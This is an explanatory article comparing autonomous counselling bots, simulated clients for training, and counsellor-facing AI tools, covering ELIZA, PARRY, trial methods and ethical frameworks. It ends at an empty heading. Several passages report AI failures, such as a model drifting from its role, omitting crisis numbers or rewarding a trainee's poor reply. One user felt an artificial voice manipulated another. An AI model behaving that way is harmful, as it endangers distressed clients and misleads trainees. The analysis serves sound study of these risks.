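# Three uses of AI in counselling: autonomous bots, simulated clients for training, and tools for counsellors

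## Counselling, text-based services and language models

In counselling, a trained person talks regularly with a client, someone in distress or difficulty, to help them understand the problem better and resolve it or live with it. Some counselling takes place in writing, by live chat or email. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive, can now plausibly write either side of such a conversation. Developers have used them to replace the counsellor, to play a client for trainees, and to assist a human counsellor out of the client's sight.

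### What a counsellor does and owes the client

Counsellors give less advice than outsiders tend to expect. Millward's leaflet for prospective clients, *Introduction to counselling and psychotherapy*, describes therapists who listen without judging and help people find their own solutions. They do not tell clients what to do, give opinions, prescribe drugs or sort out housing and debt. One-to-one sessions usually last 50 minutes to an hour and typically take place once a week. Short-term work may end after six to twelve sessions.

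The distinction between counselling and psychotherapy is loose. Iron Mill's *What's the difference between counselling and psychotherapy?* gives the usual version, in which counselling is shorter and deals with a present problem such as a bereavement, while psychotherapy lasts longer and goes deeper. Millward treats both words as umbrella terms for talking therapies. She warns that anyone in the UK can use the title of counsellor or therapist without any training, so a client's main assurance is the practitioner's membership of a professional body.

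Peer supporters have been through trouble similar to that of the people they help, and offer company and encouragement, often with little or no training. Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, call volunteers and peer supporters valuable but no substitute for qualified counsellors. Some experiments on AI assistance tested peer supporters, and a tool that improves an untrained person's messages may do little for a professional's.

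The duties a professional owes a client are fairly settled. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the largest professional organisation for the field in the UK, brought a new code, the *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026*, into force in November 2026. Members must be competent, which means having the qualifications, training and experience for the service they offer and keeping their skills up to date. They must also have regular supervision, in which they discuss their work with an experienced practitioner who is not their line manager. They must keep what clients tell them confidential and obtain informed consent, which the framework defines as free, informed and specific agreement by a person who has the capacity to decide.

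The duty to act when life is at risk can override confidentiality. BACP requires members to share information, in line with the law and their own policies, if they believe someone is in immediate danger of serious harm. Millward explains that the therapist may contact a GP, social services or the police, usually with the client's knowledge and agreement but sometimes without. She therefore advises clients to discuss the limits of confidentiality in the first session.

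Each of these duties falls on a person who can lose something by neglecting it. Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, makes this point about the United States. A chatbot has no licensing board, supervisor or code of ethics.

### Counselling by chat and by email

Text-based counselling is counselling by live chat, messaging or email, in which client and counsellor don't see or hear each other. In live chat, both are online for an agreed period and reply within seconds or minutes. In email counselling, the client writes at any time and the counsellor replies hours or days later. The delay gives both of them time to think, but leaves the client alone while waiting. The two formats can overlap. Counselling Directory's *What is online therapy and how does it work?* (2019) notes that some counsellors run instant messaging as a timed conversation and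 others much like email.

Steigerwald and colleagues argue that text-based counselling reaches people whom stigma, cost or distance would otherwise keep away. It also suits people who find it easier to write something down than say it aloud.

In text-based counselling, the counsellor loses everything they would otherwise see and hear. Moss (2025), in *AI in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, written for a UK counselling society, notes that an AI therapist cannot, for example, sit quietly with a client who is crying, hand over a box of tissues, or notice that someone has worn the same clothes for three days because changing them felt too hard. This is a good case for human therapists, as Moss intends, but a human counsellor on a chat line cannot do those things either. A silence in a chat may mean that the client is thinking, has gone to answer the door or is in danger. Steigerwald and colleagues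 add that clients can drop out of text-based counselling more easily, especially when it is by email, and that the missing cues make a crisis harder to recognise.

Clinicians can still learn a good deal from text. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, reported that psychiatrists who read only short typed interviews largely agreed on which of two patients was more paranoid. But paranoia is a favourable case, chosen partly because psychiatrists agreed about it far more reliably than about many other diagnoses.

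Demand for all kinds of counselling exceeds the supply of counsellors. Steigerwald and colleagues cite an estimate that 970 million people worldwide live with a mental disorder. They describe demand for text-based services as growing faster than professional capacity, with volunteers and peer supporters filling part of the gap. In the UK, a 2025 BACP survey found that 35% of adults had sought help from a therapist. The association also believes that 730,000 children a year will go without adequate support even after a planned expansion of mental health support teams. Lloyd reports that some Americans have turned to AI instead because of cost, long waits and a shortage of providers. Moving counselling into text does not by itself solve the shortage of counsellors, because someone still has to read and answer each message.

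A face-to-face session leaves only the counsellor's notes unless someone records and transcribes it, but a chat or email exchange is already a transcript that software can process. Steigerwald and colleagues argue that, because text has no gestures or tone of voice, an AI system can work with the same complete content that a human counsellor has. The system does receive the same words, but experiments are needed to establish whether it interprets them as an experienced counsellor would. Using a model also creates a privacy risk, because encryption protects messages on their way to the model but the system must decrypt them to process them.

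### How a language model produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software first splits the conversation so far into tokens. The model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that ends the reply. If the client has just written that she has not slept since the funeral, the opening words of a condolence will have a high probability and the opening words of a recipe almost none. Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In the second, developers adjust it towards replies that human or automated graders rate well.

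The text given to a language model is called the prompt. Developers normally begin it with instructions that the user never sees, which give the model its role. If the instructions describe a warm counsellor who asks open questions and gives a crisis line's number when a client mentions suicide, the model will continue the conversation as that counsellor. If they describe a 19-year-old student who has stopped going to lectures and avoids talking about her father, the same model, with its parameters unchanged, will write the client's side. It will also summarise the conversation for a counsellor if asked.

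An instruction in a prompt changes how likely different replies are but, unlike a rule in ordinary software, does not guarantee what the model will do, so a model used in counselling can drift out of its role or fail to give the crisis number when it should. Because the choice of tokens usually involves chance, the same message can also get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A few successful trial conversations are therefore weak evidence that the model will respond well.

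### ELIZA and PARRY

Programs that play one side of a therapeutic conversation have existed for more than fifty years. The best known is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked, hoping it would stop seeming like magic. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords, some of which took priority over others. It then used a template to split the sentence around the keyword and rearrange the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", for example, it found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and returned "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or something derived from an earlier message.

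ELIZA kept its keywords and templates in a separate file, the script, so changing the script could give the same program a different role. A prompt does something similar for a language model, but ELIZA's script also fixed the form of every possible reply in advance.

ELIZA's best-known script made it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects a client's words back and offers little direction. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose, so the user supplied the understanding that the program lacked. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and never set out to build a chatbot. People confided in it regardless. In one much-repeated story,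 which a Seton Hill University page reports second-hand, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the conversation logs.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY in the early 1970s to simulate a paranoid patient in a first interview. The program classified each of the interviewer's sentences as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable labelled anger, a physical threat raised one labelled fear, and a third, mistrust, rose with both. Kind or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then selected its answer from lists of ready-made sentences according to the topic and the levels of the three variables. When anger was high and the other two were moderate, it used a list of hostile retorts.

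To test the program, Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists each interview one real patient and PARRY by teletype, without telling them that one of the two was a machine. They then sent the paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one patient was a program, and asked which. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them were right. Of 67 computer scientists who took the same test, 32 were right. Both results are close to chance, but with only 41 psychiatrists, their true rate of correct answers could have been anywhere from about 36% to about two-thirds. The judges also could not ask their own questions, and Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both fields could interview it themselves.

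Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, mention three clinicians who tried early versions of a simulated patient and diagnosed brain damage. The program had misinterpreted their sentences and given irrelevant answers, and the clinicians mistook these errors for a symptom.

Steigerwald and colleagues describe PARRY as a program for practising interviews, which would make it a direct ancestor of today's training simulators. Colby and Hilf presented it in 1972 as a theory of how paranoid thinking works, so it resembles those simulators more in what it did than in its stated purpose. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) contains the record of a September 1972 session between PARRY and the therapist program DOCTOR. PARRY's first complaint was that people got on its nerves, and DOCTOR replied that it was not sure it had understood.

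### How researchers measure whether help works

People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later whatever they did. If a study only compares clients before and after using a chatbot, this recovery will look like an effect of the chatbot. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning participants by chance to the treatment or a comparison group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck.

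A trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. In a waiting-list control, the group gets no treatment until after the study. This accounts for natural recovery, but it does not separate the effect of the treatment itself from the effect of the attention and hope that come with any treatment. People who know they are waiting may also put off other steps that would have helped them. Trials with waiting lists therefore tend to overstate the benefit of treatment. A treatment is less likely to outperform another active form of help, but that comparison is more informative.

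Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which allows comparison between studies that used different questionnaires:

d = (difference between the two groups' average scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. If the treated group ends at 9 points on a depression scale, the control group at 12, and the standard deviation is 6, then d is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If d is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the treated group do better than the average member of the control group, so the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

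Many of these trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire. People rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Clinicians commonly treat 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and a fall of about five points as meaningful to the patient. The ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so a low total can hide an answer that needs attention the same day. Because the PHQ-9 measures only the client's symptoms, studies of trainees who practise on simulated clients, or of counsellors who work with an AI assistant, often need other measures, such as experts' ratings of a counsellor's skill or scores for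 the empathy in a message.

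## How the three uses of AI are told apart

Steigerwald and colleagues distinguish the three uses by whether the software replaces the counsellor, the client or neither. An autonomous counsellor bot takes the counsellor's place and talks to the client without a human approving each message. A simulated client takes the client's place so that a trainee can practise. A counsellor-facing tool works on the counsellor's screen, where it summarises, flags risk, suggests wording or drafts replies.

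These three uses were chosen because they recur in studies and development reports, though there are others. According to the paper that distinguishes them, ethicists have written a great deal about chatbots but very little about simulators and tools for counsellors. This gap matters because a rule designed for one use can fail in another. For example, requiring developers to tell users that they are dealing with a machine protects the clients of a bot. But when the user is a counsellor, a developer can follow this rule without the client knowing that any software is involved.

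### Five questions about each use

All three uses can run on the same model, but they differ in the position of the people around it. Steigerwald and colleagues mostly answer the five questions below in their descriptions of the uses, although they do not present their classification as a list of questions.

| Question | Autonomous counsellor bot | Simulated client | Counsellor-facing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
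| Whom does the AI address? | The client | The trainee | The counsellor |
| Who writes the words that reach the client? | The model | Nobody, as no real client is present | The counsellor, sometimes from an AI draft |
| Who can stop an error first? | The client, unless an automated filter catches it | The trainee, or a trainer who reads the transcript | The counsellor |
| Who knows that an AI is present? | The client, if the service makes it plain | The trainee and the trainer | The counsellor, and the client only if someone tells her |
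| Whom does a mistake harm? | The client, at once | The trainee, and perhaps her later clients | The client, through what the counsellor does next |

The difference in risk depends mostly on who can stop an error. No trained person reads a bot's reply before it arrives, so the first person who could notice a mistake is the client, who is already struggling. This is the main reason Steigerwald and colleagues rank bots as the most dangerous of the three. Counsellor tools have a better safeguard but a worse consent problem, because a client who doesn't know a tool is being used can't object to it.

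### One message in three settings

Suppose a client writes, "I've stopped seeing the point." She may mean the point of her job applications, of counselling, or of being alive. A competent counsellor would find out which, and would ask directly about suicide if in any doubt.

If the client is talking to a bot, the model writes a reply and she reads it within seconds. The reply may well be a question about what she means. But if it instead offers tips on motivation, as though she were talking about job applications, nobody qualified sees the tips before she does. The service may also run a filter for signs of suicide risk, though one that only searches for keywords would find none in her sentence. The client could correct the misunderstanding herself, but if she is thinking about suicide, she may just close the window.

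In a training simulator, the model writes the client's words. The developer's prompt might describe a man of 45 who has been out of work for a year and hints at despair before he will talk about it. The trainee has to notice the hint. If she answers that things will look up by spring, and the simulated client thanks her and cheers up, the model has made an error, because many real clients would have withdrawn at that point. Nobody is in danger, but the trainee has practised a poor response and seen it succeed. If no trainer reads the transcript, the first person harmed may be a client she meets a year later.

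With a counsellor-facing tool, the client writes to a human counsellor and the model receives a copy. The model might flag a sentence or draft a question for the counsellor to send. In live chat, the counsellor has the client's words in front of her and can ignore the software. In email counselling, an important sentence may be deep in a long correspondence, and a counsellor who reads only the model's summary may never see it. A missing warning can also do harm if she has come to assume that no flag means no risk. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

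A model's accuracy score cannot by itself establish that a system is safe to use, because the failure rate also depends on how the model is used. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model misses the danger in one such message in ten, and a counsellor working alone misses it in one in twenty. A bot that relies on the model then fails one client in ten. If the counsellor uses the model as a second reader, and their mistakes are independent, both miss the danger in only one message in 200. But if she stops reading carefully and relies on the model's flag, the failure rate returns to one in ten, twice her rate when working alone.

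### Where the four principles come from

To work out what each use requires, Steigerwald and colleagues looked for values on which different authorities agree. They consulted the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), two sets of guidance on AI in health from the World Health Organization (WHO), the European Union's AI Act, and academic writing on AI ethics, chatbots and counselling. They then matched provisions to broader values. For example, they link the APA code's standard on confidentiality to privacy, the one on unfair discrimination to fairness, the one on informed consent to autonomy, and those on competence and avoiding harm to accountability. They conclude that these four principles recur across all the material.

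Privacy covers both what clients disclose and the pattern of their visits, since logging in at three every morning reveals something about a client even if nobody reads the messages. Fairness means the system should not work worse for some groups, such as people who express distress through metaphor or silence. Autonomy means clients know when AI is shaping their counselling and can choose a human-only service without penalty. Accountability means an identifiable person or organisation is responsible for each part of the system, and clients can reach a human when the software cannot deal with their problem.

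The four principles match the texts cited for them less closely than they seem to, particularly in the case of the AI Act. Steigerwald and colleagues cite its provisions on human oversight in support of autonomy, but those provisions give control to the people who operate a system, which in counselling would be the service or the counsellor. The oversight requirement could be fully met even if the client had no say. They also cite Articles 61 to 65 for accountability, which fits the numbering of the 2021 draft. In the Act as adopted, the duties to monitor a system after its release and to report serious incidents are in Articles 72 and 73. The principles are still sensible enough on their own, but these mismatches weaken the claim that they simply emerge from the texts.

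One claim is that the principles stay the same but their requirements change with the AI's role. To protect privacy, for example, a bot has to obtain consent while building rapport, and keep a crisis message confidential while scanning it for danger. A simulator has no client, so the concern is for the trainee, whose recorded mistakes might interest an employer or a licensing body years later, and for any real clients whose conversations helped to train the model. A counsellor tool sends a client's words through a system the client may not know exists.

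Accountability changes just as much. A bot's operator needs to decide in advance who is responsible for a missed crisis. For a simulator, the main question according to Steigerwald and colleagues is whether practising with it improves a trainee's work with real people. A counsellor who uses an AI tool remains responsible for her decisions, even when nobody can reconstruct afterwards how the software influenced them. Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist who helped devise a rival classification, makes almost the same point in the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*: "the questions remain the same, but the impact of these questions changes."

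This is right, though the constancy comes partly from how broad the words are. For a client, autonomy means making an informed choice about her own care, while for a trainee it mostly means knowing that the client is artificial and being free to choose how difficult the exercise is. A developer who has dealt with trainees' autonomy in a simulator has therefore made no progress on clients' autonomy in a bot.

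### The missing principle

Steigerwald and colleagues leave beneficence, the duty to do good, out of their four principles, although their sources give it a prominent place. The psychologists' code opens with a principle called Beneficence and Nonmaleficence. The second of the WHO's 2021 principles is to promote human well-being and safety, which Steigerwald and colleagues list under privacy and autonomy. They also cite *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* (Vilaza and McCashin, 2021) in support of their four principles, but that paper uses five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which means making a system's workings visible and understandable. *No General Code of Ethics for All* (2024), which assessed how three language models answered mental health inquiries, also treats beneficence as part of the standard ethics of counselling.

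Because of this omission, a bot could satisfy all four principles and still do nothing for anyone's depression. It would only have to encrypt every message, treat all groups alike, disclose that it is a machine and have a named manager who answers for it. Vilaza and McCashin avoid this problem by tying beneficence to evidence: a chatbot for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, can benefit people only if someone has shown that it works. If a bot does help, withholding it from someone with six months left on a waiting list harms that person, and the four principles do not cover that harm either.

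Steigerwald and colleagues have a partial answer. They mention beneficence and non-maleficence and say that such considerations generally elaborate the four principles or vary with context. Their treatment of simulators supports this, because accountability there includes whether the training works. They could add that privacy and consent bind a service whatever the trials find, so it makes sense to settle them first. But for bots, they discuss accountability in terms of liability, transfers to humans and foreseeable failures, and not whether the client gets better. Adding a fifth principle to cover this would be simpler.

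### Scales of automation

Several other groups have divided the field by how much of the work the AI does. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages by comparing them to car automation. The assistive stage is like lane-departure warnings, the collaborative stage is like adaptive cruise control with a driver ready to take over, and the autonomous stage is like a self-driving car.

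CBT for insomnia illustrates the stages. At the assistive stage, a model chats with the client before a session to collect last week's sleep diary. At the collaborative stage, it summarises the diary, explains why spending less time in bed might help and proposes a sleep schedule. The therapist checks and adapts all of this before discussing it with the client. At the autonomous stage, the model delivers the whole course of treatment itself.

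This scale captures gradual change, which the three uses do not. A clinic could move from the first stage to the third over a few years without making one big decision. The scale also takes the task into account. The model that collects the sleep diary talks to the client without anyone approving its questions, so by position it is an autonomous bot, the category Steigerwald and colleagues call the highest-stakes. Stade and colleagues treat it as a low-risk convenience, which is surely closer to the truth, provided that the bot asks only about sleep and someone has planned for clients who mention suicide while filling in the diary.

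Simulated clients have no natural place on the scale because they don't treat anyone. Stade and colleagues accommodate them by also sorting applications by whether they are meant for patients, therapists, trainees or supervisors. This second scheme is similar to the division into three uses.

Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, object to the car analogy. The passenger in a self-driving car can go to sleep, and a client in therapy cannot. Successful therapy requires her to be highly engaged, so a perfect AI therapist would make its user more active. Their own scale has five levels and measures technical ability:

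- A level 1 system has textbook knowledge.
- Level 2 means that it can carry out single techniques within a session.
- At level 3 it stays coherent over several sessions.
- Level 4 covers most of a typical course of treatment with occasional human help.
- A level 5 system could treat almost anyone.

Schuster's group separates how able a system is from how far people leave it alone with clients, though the word "autonomous" can cover both. In the 1960s, ELIZA replied without human approval but had almost no ability. The taxonomy also separates ability from results, since a system might perform every technique correctly and still not make people better. The three uses classify systems only by their position, so a very poor bot and an excellent one would fall into the same category.

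In *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy*, Imel, Creed and colleagues (2026) distinguish bots that generate their own replies from scripted bots, which choose among sentences that a person wrote in advance. A scripted bot can choose the wrong sentence, sometimes appallingly so, but a clinician can read every sentence it might ever send, which nobody can do for a language model. Steigerwald and colleagues put both kinds under one heading, although the risks of the two differ a good deal.

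Another of Imel's categories is AI that evaluates therapists. It gives clinicians feedback on real sessions but does not help them write anything. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In*, the choice among the framework's categories should depend on clinical risk, the evidence, the complexity of the judgement required and whether a human is available as backup.

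### Tool, agent or fictional character

Philosophers have instead asked what kind of thing a client is talking to. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) ask whether it is a tool or an agent. If a chatbot is a tool, like a workbook, people mainly need to know whether it works and who is responsible for using it. If it is an agent, they also need to know whether to trust it and whether it can take responsibility for what it tells them. They conclude that conversational AI is not an equal conversational partner, as a human therapist is, and that its role should therefore be limited to specific functions.

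The tool-or-agent analysis concentrates on self-knowledge, self-understanding and relationships, which are left out when bots are classified by their position between client and service. Two bots can hold the same position but differ in how much it matters whether they understand the client. It hardly matters for a bot that teaches a breathing exercise, but it matters a lot for one that explains to a client why she resents her mother, because she may base her picture of herself on the answer. The tool-or-agent question is much less help with errors, because it doesn't identify who should have caught them. The title of a published commentary, *Tools, Agents or Something Different?* (2023), also suggests the choice may be too narrow.

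Sedlakova has since suggested a third option in the University of Zurich's *AI in psychotherapy* (2025), which is to think of conversational AI as a fictional character instead of a digital therapist. People can be moved by a character in a novel while knowing the character isn't real. On this view, a chatbot could be useful in a similar way, as long as its makers are open about the simulation and it complements professional work.

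Treating chatbots as interactive fiction avoids an unproductive argument about whether they "really" empathise, but clients may not be able to keep the fiction in mind. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that this approach yields some insight but does not remove the dangers of dependence, exploitation and delusion. Unlike a novel, a chatbot replies to its user at any hour. *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026) mentions a view that people trust whatever appears trustworthy and handles social interaction well. If that view is right, labelling a chatbot as fictional won't do much to limit clients' trust in it.

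The idea of a fictional attitude fits simulated clients much better than it fits bots. A trainee knows that she is in a role play, and everyone involved has agreed to the pretence. With a bot, designers would have to create and maintain that attitude in people who are often in distress.

### The artificial third

*The Artificial Third* (Haber, Levkovich and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychoanalysis, where writers have long used "the third" for something present in therapy besides therapist and patient. The analyst Thomas Ogden used the term for an abstract product of their relationship. Haber and colleagues argue that AI makes the third tangible, because therapist and patient can now talk to it as well as about it.

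They offer three questions for both parties. How well do we understand this system's limitations and how its developers shaped its values? Is the system becoming central to the therapy at the patient's expense? What does the human therapist add?

The second of these is the most useful, because it applies even when the AI never communicates with the client. A client who learns that software scores every session for progress may start to talk in a way that she hopes will score well, and her counsellor may do the same. The five-question table would not reveal this, because it treats the AI as a channel for words and errors, while the idea of the artificial third is about how the AI's presence changes the way two people behave towards each other. For the same reason, the idea doesn't help a service decide on procedures, such as who reads a risk alert at midnight.

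### Arrangements that mix the uses

Steigerwald and colleagues list several hybrids and leave their ethics for later work. The classification works best for hybrids if it is applied to each function of a product at a given moment, rather than to the product as a whole.

Limbic Access, which handles self-referrals to the UK's National Health Service and sends structured risk reports to clinicians, fits two of the three categories. Steigerwald and colleagues classify systems that screen and refer clients as autonomous bots. Limbic Access is one while it questions clients, and a clumsy question affects them directly. It is also a tool for counsellors because it writes the report, where an omission misleads a clinician who hasn't met the client and has nothing to compare the report with. A service needs safeguards for both uses.

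*A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes stepped care, in which clients start with the least intensive treatment that suits them and move up if it fails. Screening bots fit into this model, which depends on somebody noticing when a treatment has failed. If the same bot delivers the first step and assesses whether it has worked, its misunderstanding of a client may keep that client on the first step.

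An AI that addresses both client and therapist is harder to classify. Haber and colleagues imagine a system that listens to a live session, points out patterns to both people, and suggests interventions to the therapist. This avoids the worst problem with counsellor tools, because the client knows about the AI, and the worst problem with bots, because a therapist is present. But the client and therapist receive the AI's remarks at the same time, so the therapist can respond to a bad one but can't prevent it.

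*The externalization of internal experiences in psychotherapy through generative artificial intelligence* describes tools that turn a client's inner voices into images and into characters he can talk with, with his therapist beside him. The client found the experience profound, sometimes felt more exposed than he was ready for, and said he would not want to use the tools without the therapist there. He also felt that one of the artificial voices had manipulated another. This is one person's account of a proof of concept, so it can't show that the method works, but it suggests that a therapist's presence protects the client even when the therapist does not control the AI's words.

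Bots that clients use between sessions form part of blended care, in which a professional and a client do some of the work in meetings and some through software. Herbener and colleagues suggest that bots could monitor symptoms, follow up on the treatment plan or run some sessions themselves. Schuster and colleagues expect reliable systems of this sort to become a kind of third member alongside the professional and the client.

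A client who uses a bot between counselling sessions is alone with it, and having a counsellor changes little unless the counsellor reads the transcripts. Reading them lets her catch the bot's errors, though only days later, and the client needs to know that she is doing so. If she doesn't read them, both she and the client may feel more protected than they are.

The classification works least well for AI that serves only the client. Some tools translate or summarise a counsellor's messages at the client's request, and the counsellor may not know about it. The table sorts uses by who writes the words that reach the client, but here the important words may be the ones that reach the counsellor. If a client writes in another language that she has stopped seeing the point, and the software translates this as "I don't understand the point", the counsellor, who is the only person trained to notice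 the danger, sees a request for clarification instead of a possible warning.

Clients also consult general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT without anyone planning it. In *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, therapists described clients who used such systems for journalling, homework and advice, including one who asked ChatGPT what to do after a row with his roommate and was told to apologise. The therapists mostly saw this as helpful, but they were talking about people who were already in therapy and whose chatbot use they knew about.

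*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* recommends that clinicians ask clients about their AI use, including what it is like when they cannot use AI and how they decide when to trust it. Asking seems the right response to this hybrid, because no design can prevent it and counsellors therefore have to find out that it is happening.

### Where the classification claims too much

Simulators put no real client at risk during the exercise, but they can put the trainee's later clients at risk. Steigerwald and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call them "genuinely risk-free" places to rehearse. A bot's bad reply goes to one person, while a counsellor who learns a bad habit from a simulator can repeat it with every client. A simulator that stereotypes a group could also pass that stereotype on to a whole year of trainees.

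The paper later acknowledges this, warning that trainees may master scripted cases and remain unprepared for real ones, and that biased training can shape entire cohorts. Every way of training counsellors has this problem, though, including role play between students, and practising on real people has a worse one. "No client is at risk during practice" would be accurate and keep most of the claim's appeal.

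They also write that counsellor-facing tools improve a counsellor's performance "without altering" communication with the client. That description fits a program that files session notes, but not two of their own examples, which are designed to change what the other person reads. HAILEY suggests more empathetic wording to peer supporters in live conversations, and Reply+ rewrites a draft to match a chosen interpersonal stance.

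The best reply is that the counsellor makes each message her own by approving it, as she might adopt a phrase from a supervisor. This holds only while she reads and judges the text. Stade and colleagues warn that busy therapists may fail to check or adapt AI drafts, especially if managers give them more clients because they have AI to help. A counsellor who sends drafts unedited is using the tool almost as a bot that writes under her name. It would be better to divide tools for counsellors into two groups, according to whether the AI's wording can reach the client.

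The statement that autonomous bots face "insurmountable limitations" combines several claims. One is that no training data can replace clinical education and supervised practice, which is a prediction about performance that researchers can test. In *Mind Companion* (2026), professional psychotherapists assessed replies from a language model and from human therapists, and the model could match or exceed the humans on verbal content. The psychotherapists judged isolated replies rather than a course of treatment, and the study still calls for clinical oversight, but the result is evidence against calling the limitation insurmountable. In *Waiting for a digital therapist*, Grodniewicz and Hohol describe three serious challenges for psychotherapy delivered by AI and believe that all of them can eventually be overcome.

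An organisation could connect a bot to an on-call counsellor or an emergency line, so the claim that bots cannot summon emergency services does not describe a technical limit. Whether an organisation should do this depends on false alarms, privacy and the law. Compulsory treatment requires legal authority, which human counsellors on chat lines usually lack too. Only the claim that a machine cannot care about the client in return seems to describe a limit in principle. People who accept that claim can still disagree about how much it matters to someone who wants help with insomnia.

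A more charitable reading is that Steigerwald and colleagues are describing current systems and want the burden of proof to fall on anyone who would leave a suicidal person alone with one. That is a reasonable argument for trials and safeguards, but the word "insurmountable" weakens it.

The same research group builds simulated clients, automated feedback for trainees and CAIA, a tool that summarises long email exchanges for counsellors. It therefore has a stake in two of the three uses, and it ranks the other, autonomous bots, as the most dangerous. Steigerwald and colleagues point out that the investigators in a trial of the chatbot Woebot held shares in its maker, and that employees of another chatbot company, Wysa, co-wrote a study of its product. They make no similar remark when they describe their own systems.

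The problem is common in this field. The University of Utah article discloses that Zac Imel, whose framework also presents fully autonomous therapy as the riskiest kind, co-founded Lyssn, a company that sells AI for evaluating and improving behavioural health services. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, because the case for it rests on the fact that nobody qualified reads a bot's message before the client does, which anyone can check independently.

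## Autonomous counsellor bots: how they work and whether they help

A counselling bot is a language model surrounded by software that controls what text the model receives and can change what the client sees. Trials of these bots are mostly small and short. They give fair evidence that chatbots can relieve depression a little, but much weaker evidence that the clinical software around the model causes the improvement.

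### From the client's message to the reply

Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) built a bot on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to teach the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help therapy in which adults imagine comforting the child they once were. Their paper, *Structure Matters*, describes the bot in enough detail to trace how it processes a message.

The conversation has 12 stages. It begins with a greeting and intake questions about how the client feels, then moves to what has happened to her, an exercise, her feedback on it, and a close. To decide when to move on, the software sends the model a separate request to judge whether she has said enough about her feelings and circumstances. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a similar arrangement for CBT, in which a second model tracks the time and steers the first from building rapport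 to working on the problem and wrapping up.

An intake interview at a counselling service also determines whether the service is suitable for the client. A bot that talks to everyone who logs on has no such step unless its developer adds one.

Developers can set the bot's method through prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting, the cheaper option, means writing instructions for the model. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* recommends drafting these instructions with therapists, so that they turn techniques such as Socratic questioning into precise directions and forbid the model to diagnose. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States fine-tuned their bot, Therabot, on therapy dialogues curated by experts. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level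 mental health symptoms* reports that the work behind Therabot took over 100,000 human hours. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the method no longer depends on instructions alone, but the bot's replies are still probabilistic.

A language model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the software has to send it the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, each time. Therabot's software sends the model the prompt, the conversation history and the client's latest message together. Over weeks, a full history becomes unwieldy, so Elahimanesh's bot has the model write a short summary after every three messages and passes those summaries on. The model can't use anything a summary leaves out. If a client says that her brother killed himself and the summary records only a family bereavement, later replies may not take the suicide into account.

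The same bot chooses its exercises from a library of 27. The software first removes any that don't suit the client's day and stage in the programme. The model then picks one of the rest and rewrites it to fit her situation.

Most purpose-built bots have a safety filter. Therabot uses a separate classifier to look for signs of crisis. When it finds them, it brings up a flashing button that connects the client to emergency and crisis lines. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the project, told Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that the classifier is sometimes triggered by people who are talking about death but have no intention of acting on it.

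Elahimanesh and colleagues randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to the staged bot, to a single prompt with the same therapeutic content, or to GPT-4o with almost no instructions. After eight days, users rated the staged bot's naturalness at 4.0 out of 5, against 3.0 and 3.2 for the other two. One likely reason is that its messages were shorter, averaging 230 characters against 635 for plain GPT-4o. Plain GPT-4o scored highest for empathy, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

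### Scripted bots, purpose-built bots and ChatGPT

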